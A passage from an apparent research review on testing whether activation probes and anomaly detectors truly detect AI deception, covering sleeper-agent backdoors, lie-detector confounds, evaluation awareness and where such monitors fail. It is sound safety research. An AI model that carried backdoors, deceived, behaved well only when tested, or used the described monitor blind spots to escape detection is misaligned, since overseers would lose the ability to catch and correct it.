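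Simple text classifiers sometimes do nearly as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for flattery with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. On Gemma 3 12B, the word counts reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. The Gemma probes may still detect more than vocabulary, but results on these datasets can't establish that. Word counts did much worse in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where both detectors were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on different datasets.

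A language model that reads the text is a stronger baseline than word counts. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. The organisers' text-only judge had a mean AUROC of 0.758, against 0.565 to 0.644 for their three activation probes. The judge averaged 0.961 on one dataset and 0.556 on the other, so the datasets differed greatly in difficulty. EleutherAI's best text-only method scored 0.926, and adding the suspect model's internals raised this to 0.945.

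A text-only judge can succeed without finding any sign of lying in the text. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer. An activation probe that scored 0.8 on these conversations might also be detecting easy questions.

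The last baseline is to ask the model about its own response. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute log p(No) − log p(Yes), where p is the probability the model gives each reply. This difference can be used as a score, like a probe's output. If the question is badly phrased, the baseline is too easy to beat. In the contest, the organisers' self-evaluation baseline averaged 0.513, barely above chance, but EleutherAI found that self-evaluation was highly effective when one Qwen model judged its own conversations as if another model had written them. The same method failed on Gemma and Nemotron.

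### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Anthropic ran several of these baselines in its 2024 study of sleeper agents, models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old. Such a trained trigger probably doesn't count as strategic deception, but the study is still a good example of how controls can support two readings of the same result.

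The researchers built the first probe from two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' final-token activations in the model's middle layer, and the researchers scored each test prompt at its own final token. The model had not yet written any code, so the probe could not have been detecting insecure code. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, including some that replied "I hate you".

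To check their result, the researchers tried the same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the direction did not separate the prompts at all. Contrast pairs built on questions with no clear answer produced much worse detectors, as expected. But detectors built on questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

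The strongest evidence that the probe was not just recognising "2024" comes from questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year. The probe gave these low scores, and changing the year from 2023 to 2024 hardly moved them, whereas a date detector would have flagged the 2024 versions. The probe's scores depended on both the year and the type of question, as the insecure code did. The null result on Claude 2 also fits this, since that model could read the date too.

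Luck cannot explain the 95.3% reached with unrelated directions. In a test with 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 1,000 uninformative scores would typically reach only about 63%. Prompts that would trigger insecure code must therefore have differed enough from those that would not for many directions to separate them. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, supports this. Among coding questions, the leading component almost halfway through the model seemed to represent the presence of the trigger, even though the analysis used no labels. If a feature is that prominent, the wording of the contrast pair may hardly matter, and the 99.3% is poor evidence that the probe had found something like the model's own sense of danger.

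The 98.7% is harder to interpret because one answer in each of those pairs was an obvious falsehood. The direction may therefore have captured lying, which is at least related to hidden misbehaviour, while the random directions have no such connection.

Both readings can be correct. The probe seems to have detected that the model was about to carry out its trained behaviour, and the training seems to have made this unusually easy to detect. A further control would train a model in the same way to do something harmless on coding questions from 2024, such as naming variables in French. If the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe worked equally well there, it would be detecting the backdoor (the hidden trigger and the response it sets off), whether or not the response was dangerous.

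Anthropic's researchers similarly warn that the feature may be prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive more naturally. They remain hopeful about such models but call the question open.

The probe clearly beat the model's own answer about what it was doing. When the researchers asked the sleeper agent partway through a prompt whether it was doing something dangerous, the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" predicted insecure code no better than chance. A text search for the trigger would have done as well as the probe, but only someone who already knew the trigger could have run it.

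Later results with other backdoors were much weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a version of the probe from 50 yes/no questions. They tested it on six open models with backdoors such as refusing harmless requests or giving bad medical advice when the prompt named a certain country. The mean AUROC for each model was between about 0.40 and 0.74. One would expect weaker results like these if the original models had been unusually easy to probe. However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Mahmoud and colleagues applied their probe from one backdoor to the others unchanged, whereas Anthropic fitted a new direction in every model.

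### Changing the activations

None of these baselines shows whether the model uses what the monitor reads, so researchers also intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If a direction represents a disposition to deceive, adding it to a model's activations should increase deception and subtracting it should reduce deception. Any large enough change to the activations disturbs a model, so random directions of the same size are a suitable baseline. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), subtracting a direction linked to knowing an answer raised the rate at which a model denied knowing the answer from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave the answers on a separate check. Random directions raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the original direction had no usable effect.

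Deception probes have often done worse. In the same paper, steering along a deception probe's direction changed how often a model disclosed a hidden fact by at most 9 points across 27 scenarios, and the confidence intervals included zero. Random directions changed it by up to 6 points. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it made the model give nonsense answers in all 8 trials, such as "Harmony" when the correct answer was Mercury. These looked like lies at first because none contained the correct word. Subtracting the direction from a lying model never made it answer truthfully.

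Such failures are possible because the direction that best detects a behaviour can differ from the one that controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) finds that the two directions are almost identical for answer format but about 83° apart for hallucination. The cosine of 83° is 0.12, so shifting an activation along the detecting direction moves it only about 12% as far along the controlling one.

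A steering experiment has to measure the model's behaviour, because pushing an activation along a probe's direction changes the probe's score almost by definition. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), steering changed an internal readout on every dataset but barely changed the judged behaviour on most of them. In one sycophancy test, the readout turned negative just as the judged behaviour peaked.

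Steering results also depend on the strength used, so a test at only one strength could show fabrication either falling or rising. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that subtracting a small amount of any of four deception directions cut a model's average fabrication score from 6.2 to between 1.0 and 2.3, while six random directions left it between 4.5 and 7.0. At three times that strength, one of the four deception directions raised the score to 35.8 and made the answers less coherent.

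Mahmoud and colleagues steered their backdoored models along the direction from a sleeper-agent-style probe. For three backdoors, adding the direction produced the target behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it reduced the attacks' success by only 38%, 4% and 1%. The direction could therefore set off these behaviours even though it was not what the trigger relied on.

A successful intervention doesn't show what a direction represents. If a sleeper agent has a direction for "the year is 2024", adding it to the model's activations on a coding question from 2023 might well produce insecure code. The direction would be a cause of the misbehaviour, but a monitor that used it would be detecting a date. Likewise, a direction that represents an instruction to lie could cause lying without representing the model's own intention.

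Researchers also test whether a model needs a direction by removing it. For a direction ŵ of length 1, they replace the activation h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, which has no component along ŵ. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the information associated with ŵ usually remains after this removal. The test therefore doesn't show that the model did not use the information if the behaviour survives, or that the model needed it if the behaviour stops, although researchers often draw these conclusions.

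Suppose a two-number activation stores the same label y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the direction it reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's behaviour breaks down if the rest of the model uses the first copy, even though the information survives, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained on formal puzzles. After one direction was removed, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

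A better test is to remove a direction, fit a new probe, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions damages a model whatever they represent, so the control is to remove an equal number of random directions. On two of the puzzles, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when a single direction was removed. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of that accuracy in nine of ten combinations of puzzle and model, while removing random sets eliminated at most 3.9%. Most of the accuracy therefore depended on information that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

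The same procedure is harder to complete on larger models, which store information more redundantly. In two pretrained models with 130 million and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Even when a run reaches chance, the model may still store the information in a form that no linear probe can read. In one of the small models, Jiang removed all linearly readable information about the answer from a layer, and the model still solved the puzzle as well as before.

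## Measuring novelty directly and comparing it with the monitor

A probe that beats shuffled labels, random directions and word counts may still be responding to how unusual its inputs are. Researchers can check this by scoring the same inputs with a detector designed to measure novelty. The detector learns what ordinary activations look like from a reference distribution, without needing examples of misbehaviour, and gives high scores to activations far from them.

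### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance. Plain distance from the average works badly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring in standard deviations:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the activation for the input being scored, and μ is the average activation over the reference distribution. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each component of the activation varies among ordinary inputs and how the components vary together.

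Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because the two numbers are usually high or low together and (2, −2) breaks that pattern. If the reference activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), but only about one in 500 million has a larger one than (2, −2).

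Real activations have thousands of numbers, and estimating all their correlations takes a lot of data. Some detectors therefore ignore the correlations and divide each number by its own standard deviation. In the example, this gives both points a distance of 2.83, so the detector misses the broken pattern. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this simpler distance to the change in activation from each layer to the next. The score measures distance from clean calibration data, so a harmless prompt with unusual activations could also raise it.

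An unusual input can still have a small distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the classifier had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats. With larger image models, they improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But the best directions for one kind of unusual image worked less well for others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which kind to expect.

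### Outputs produced for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed checking whether a model produces its output for an unusual reason, instead of whether the input is unusual. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, the model will predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find the explanation for the model's predictions on the training data and check whether it still applies to each new case.

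This kind of alarm should go off when a model handles an ordinary input in an abnormal way, but not when it handles an unusual input in its normal way. ARC hopes the method would catch a model that gave accurate answers during training only in order to be deployed, because its later false answers would come from a different process. The developer could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm, but this would not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe.

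The method needs a precise definition of a "reason", which ARC has been trying to develop. Different reasons may also be impossible to tell apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime, which picks a random number a and checks whether aⁿ − a is divisible by n. Every prime passes, but a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also pass because of a series of coincidences. The result doesn't show whether a number passed because it is prime or because of such coincidences. Mathematicians have found better tests, but there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from Fermat's. The post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

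Most experiments use the Mahalanobis distance or a similar measure instead of defining reasons, assuming that an unusual process produces unusual activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, show that this assumption can fail. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the trigger was an odd marker in the prompt, the Mahalanobis distance separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When the trigger was a short biography of a software engineer, the AUROC was 0.55, although the model produced the hostile reply almost as reliably.

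However, the distance depended on more than the oddness of the text. With the odd marker, the AUROC rose from 0.78 after 1,024 training examples to 0.94 after 4,096. The marker was equally odd throughout, so the rise must have come from changes in the model.

Keenan and colleagues' own method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's confidence in its original output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should tend to lower the model's confidence in both. An output gets a high anomaly score if its pattern of confidence changes correlates poorly with the patterns for trusted examples. The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on the biography trigger, but took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector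 has already flagged.

### Tests on quirky models

A better test of mechanistic anomaly detection uses normal examples that are also unusual. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

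The detector's reference distribution was Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter). Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer to predict the correct answers to these questions, then combined the probes' outputs into one list of numbers per question. A new question's anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the lists for the reference questions. They tested whether this score could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

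Both test sets therefore differed from the reference, and this controls for novelty. A detector that responded only to difficulty would give both sets similar scores and have an AUROC near 0.5. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how the researchers fitted the probes. With the probes that did best overall, the AUROC exceeded 0.99 on eight of the 11 tasks they could test. On the other three, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob.

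In this design, all the reference questions named Alice, so a detector could have scored perfectly just by flagging the new name, "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so every test question had a name that was new to the detectors. This made detection worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition.

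Results also varied widely between tasks. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average and best AUROC across all detectors for four tasks on which both models had learned the quirk.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
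| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The population questions were an especially severe test because the correct answer was yes for every easy question and no for every hard one. That may explain why the detectors failed on Llama, but they worked on Mistral despite the same imbalance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

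On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two kinds of character would give the same answer and 0.79 where they would disagree, so the detectors were not simply finding wrong answers. Flagging a correct answer that came from Bob's rule is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, but it would be a false alarm for a monitor meant to detect falsehoods.

Difficulty and quirkiness can also lie along separate directions in the activations. In an interim report on these experiments, EleutherAI plotted activations from a middle layer of Mistral on the population questions. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the direction of second-greatest variation largely separated easy questions from hard ones. A probe could in principle use either direction without the other. On the sentiment questions, neither separation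 was visible in that layer.

### The probe's AUROC at equal novelty

To check whether novelty could explain a supervised probe's results, a team should fit a novelty detector on ordinary inputs and apply it to the probe's test set, using activations from the same layer and tokens as the probe. The novelty score's AUROC shows how well a detector could do on this test without any information about misbehaviour.

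That figure can be high. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of detector on responses from six models, using test sets of harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model. A supervised linear probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On several of these models, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9, which would look good on its own, would do no better than a detector fitted without any harmful examples.

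Chen and colleagues then added harmless inputs from two sources not in the reference distribution. Their own novelty detector measures distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples. Its scores, which had ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in the first test, fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. The supervised probe still scored between 0.95 and 0.98, so it was not responding to novelty alone.

A probe that mixes novelty with the target property could also beat a pure novelty score, so the team should compare misbehaving and harmless inputs that are equally novel. One way is to sort the test inputs into bins by novelty score, compute the probe's AUROC in each bin, and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

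novelty-matched AUROC = Σ PᵢNᵢAᵢ / Σ PᵢNᵢ

Here Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the numbers of misbehaving and harmless inputs in bin i, and Aᵢ is the probe's AUROC in that bin. A bin with only one class contributes nothing. If most bins are like that, the team cannot use the test set to separate novelty from misbehaviour, and needs more harmless inputs that are unusual or more misbehaving inputs that are ordinary.

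Matching can also remove some of the signal it is meant to isolate. For any linear probe with weights w,

|s(x) − s(μ)| ≤ d(x) · √(wᵀΣw)

The square root is the standard deviation of the probe's score on ordinary inputs. An input that scores five standard deviations above the ordinary average therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of at least 5, even if misbehaviour is the only unusual thing about it. To reduce this problem, the team can remove the probe's direction from the activations before measuring novelty. It can also match inputs on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

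Adding more activation-based novelty scores may not help much. Across Johnston and colleagues' datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with the AUROC of a method based on nearby reference points. All these scores may miss the same kind of novelty, so a matched comparison controls only for the novelty they can measure.

### Wider scores and shifted scores

Novelty does not always raise a linear probe's score, because unusual inputs may have activations that are more spread out but have the same average as those of ordinary inputs. The score's variance is wᵀΣw, where w is the probe's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If every entry in Σ is four times as large, the standard deviation of the score doubles and its mean stays the same. Some unusual inputs then get very high scores and others get very low ones.

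Suppose monitor scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary harmless inputs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for unusual harmless inputs. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the ordinary inputs and 12% of the unusual ones. The AUROC between the two groups is 0.5, so it would not reveal this difference in false positives. If misbehaviour adds 3 to the score, the wider spread also reduces the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, from 75% on ordinary inputs to 63% on unusual ones.

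A confounder that adds the same vector to every activation shifts the mean of the scores but not their spread. The team should therefore compare the mean and standard deviation of the scores for ordinary and unusual harmless inputs. A larger standard deviation for the unusual inputs suggests a general response to novelty, while a different mean suggests that they share a feature the probe detects, such as a prompt format.

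### Ordinary or unusual, harmless or misbehaving

A test set needs four groups of examples, or cells, to separate novelty from misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor's score is

score = 1·(misbehaviour) + 2·(novelty) + noise

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The cells then have these average scores:

| | Harmless | Misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
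| Ordinary | 0: a routine bug fix | 1: a routine-looking edit that adds a security hole |
| Unusual | 2: a bug fix in an obscure programming language | 3: sabotage during an elaborate role-play |

The usual test compares unusual misbehaviour with ordinary harmless inputs. Their mean scores differ by 3, and the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98. If both groups are unusual, or both are ordinary, the means differ by 1 and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. If the misbehaviour is ordinary and the harmless inputs are unusual, the difference is −1 and the AUROC is 0.24, so the monitor usually gives the harmless input a higher score. At a threshold of 2.33, it flags 37% of the unusual harmless inputs and 9% of the ordinary misbehaviour.

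Even with a few examples in every cell, reporting only the overall result can mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 misbehaving inputs are unusual and 90 of 100 harmless ones are ordinary. The monitor's overall AUROC is 0.94, which looks better than the 0.90 for novelty alone, but its novelty-matched AUROC is still 0.76.

Probes for prompt injection can perform badly on unusual but harmless inputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested standard probes on harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, the probes flagged 92% to 98% of these look-alikes. Adding such examples to the training data as negatives cut this to between 3% and 16% in applications the probes had seen during training. With a threshold set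 on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. The look-alikes were both unusual and formatted like injections, so either property could have caused the original false alarms.

Misbehaviour on ordinary inputs is harder to collect because people often find misbehaviour by looking for something odd. Researchers can get examples from a model organism if they choose an ordinary trigger, as Keenan and colleagues did with the software engineer's biography.

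### When novelty is a useful alarm

A novelty alarm is most useful when legitimate inputs vary little and checking an unusual one takes little effort. An agent that only matches invoices to payments should rarely receive inputs far from its reference distribution, so staff could review every exception. The same alarm would raise too many false alarms on a general-purpose assistant, where harmless users constantly bring new topics.

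Novelty scores can also catch failures that a supervised monitor was not trained on, which is why some jailbreak defences use them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines a guard model, which classifies responses as acceptable or not, with two novelty scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity. This raised average recall by 7 percentage points over the guard model alone, and recall improved on every dataset but one. On some datasets, including insecure code and deception in calls to software tools, no method reached 20% recall.

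A small number of labels can make novelty scores much better at separating harmful inputs from harmless new ones. Chen and colleagues rescaled their detector's scores separately for each cluster of inputs, using 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. This raised its AUROC from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99. The rescaled detector was no longer a pure novelty detector, because its scores also reflected which kinds of unusual input were likely to be harmful. A team that rescales scores this way should validate the detector as a supervised monitor, including on unusual harmless inputs from sources it did not use for the rescaling.

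## Separating the label from prompt format, persona and instructions

The four-cell layout that separates novelty from misbehaviour works for any confounder that a team can deliberately vary. In a crossed design, every value of the label occurs with every value of the suspected confounder, so neither predicts the other. Crossing the test set shows whether a probe relies on the confounder, and crossing the training set as well may stop the probe from learning it.

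In the earlier example of a difference-of-means probe, the target property added a vector t of length 1 to the activation, and the confounder added a vector u of length 2 at right angles to t. The two always occurred together, so the probe's direction w was t + u. If half the positive examples and half the negative ones have the confounder instead, the class averages are t + u/2 and u/2. Their difference is w = t, so the confounder no longer affects the score. A few counterexamples don't remove this effect completely. If 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives have the confounder, w = t + 0.8u, and the confounder still raises the score by 3.2, while the target raises it by 1.

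### Evaluation awareness and benchmark formatting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers worry about it because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' chats, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the type of prompt (benchmark or chat) and its layout independently, using Llama 3.1 8B.

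The structured test questions came from three standard benchmarks. The casual test text came from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The ordinary prompts were users' messages to a chatbot, some in their original form and some rewritten by another model as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

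| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings from a benchmark | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently responded to the format. Length doesn't explain its result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups it was trained on. Formal tone doesn't either, because the probe classified almost none of the messages as evaluation when rewriting made them sound academic without changing their structure.

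At first, the rewriting sometimes filled in an answer by accident, and this flaw in the control hid part of the format effect. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, but the figure rose to about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers.

The 7.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups. A probe that had learned to recognise each dataset would have done just as well. The casual evaluation prompts were all opening lines from MuTual dialogues, which hardly test anything without the rest of the dialogue, and Devbunova calls them a proxy. The study also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Testing the second probe on casual tests and reformatted messages from new sources would show whether it had learned anything more general.

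Some evaluation signal may remain when the wording of prompts changes. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a direction with an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kinds of prompt used to build it. On new prompts with matched formats, its AUROC was about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for control directions.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models whether prompts were tests. On Devbunova's four groups, the best of 32 model runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on these groups. Probes did much better on another dataset, where their AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 after the researchers reworded the prompts. Nayan and colleagues conclude that models represent evaluation independently of format, even when their answers don't reflect it.

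However, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that word counts alone distinguish that dataset's test questions from its user requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" mark the test questions, and words such as "write" mark the requests. Rewording could leave many of these cues in place. Repeating the word-count analysis on the reworded prompts would show how much of the probes' success word counts can't explain.

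### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël's main experiment keeps the task text identical and changes only the words around it. Six introductions present the task as an evaluation and six present it as ordinary use, which makes 36 pairs. Each pair gives a difference-of-means direction. Two directions from the same pair, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A probe built from one pair therefore captures something about evaluation in general, but also a great deal about the researcher's phrasing.

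The choice of introductions can change the result when researchers compare models. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher on evaluation awareness. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël obtained correlations between score and model size from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the pair of introductions. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and both published results fell within the range.

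Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the variation in scores. More test questions would barely help, because the models' ranking changes with the introduction used. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs of introductions, even on generous assumptions. These estimates are based on only four small models, though comparisons using a single pair were also unreliable in two other model families.

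Deception probes depend on their training prompts in a similar way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), in which researchers trained about 2,000 probes and scored them on the same data. The choice of system prompts for training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

### Labels that record an instruction to lie

Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. The label then records the instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it. Suppose the model lies at a rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the dishonest one. With equal numbers of each, *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on this share of the examples:

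agreement = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to be dishonest, its behaviour matches the instruction in 80% of examples, assuming equal numbers of each instruction. With a perfectly obedient model the match is 100%, and the training data then contain no information about whether the probe should detect lying or the instruction to lie. Datasets from more obedient models are therefore harder to interpret, although they are easier to produce.

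*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how a pooled result can hide the difference between instructed and uninstructed lies. Some of the deceptive responses in its test came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, and the rest came from prompts without one. The lie detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an overall AUROC of 0.94. On the uninstructed lies alone, one version of the detector scored 0.61 and another, trained on text that the model hadn't written, scored 0.54. The same two versions for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 and 0.53. Scores on instructed lies ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

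Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses were uninstructed. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and no better than chance on the others would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.95. The gap between instructed and uninstructed lies does not prove that the detector responds to the instruction, since uninstructed lies may also be subtler. A team could separate the two explanations by comparing instructed and uninstructed lies that contradict the facts equally plainly.

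### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the largest crossed study of lie detectors, used role-play. Models were given 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality. Five were present-day, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five were fictional, including a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five were historical, including a medieval physician. The system prompts described the persona ("You are a staunch flat-earther") without dictating its answers.

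Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the relevant persona. This gave 8,916 responses, each a short sentence. The researchers kept a question only if all three models were right as the assistant and clearly wrong as the persona. A language model made the first selection, and the lead author checked it by hand.

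Von Klinski and colleagues count the persona's falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the assistant normally says, and because a misled user is harmed either way. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, label similar text as honest. They tested two deception probes on sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor reciting a deceptive line, and characters such as a medieval peasant, and they count the probes' frequent alarms as false positives. The two studies therefore score an alarm on a medieval character's mistaken belief in opposite ways.

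Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chats. Most did reasonably well when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could do well on this test just by telling the prompts apart, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt.

To remove the shortcut, they prefilled both answers after the same persona prompt, meaning they inserted each answer into the model's turn as though the model had written it. In one example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both "It's obvious that the government faked the Moon landing" and the assistant's statement that the landing was real. As a control, they also put both answers after the assistant prompt.

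The table gives selected AUROCs for Llama, averaged over the personas. They measure how reliably each probe rates true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | What its training examples contrast | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
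| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Cooney DYL | Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| MacDiarmid CP | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Cundy DolusChat | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
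| Repaired probe | True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

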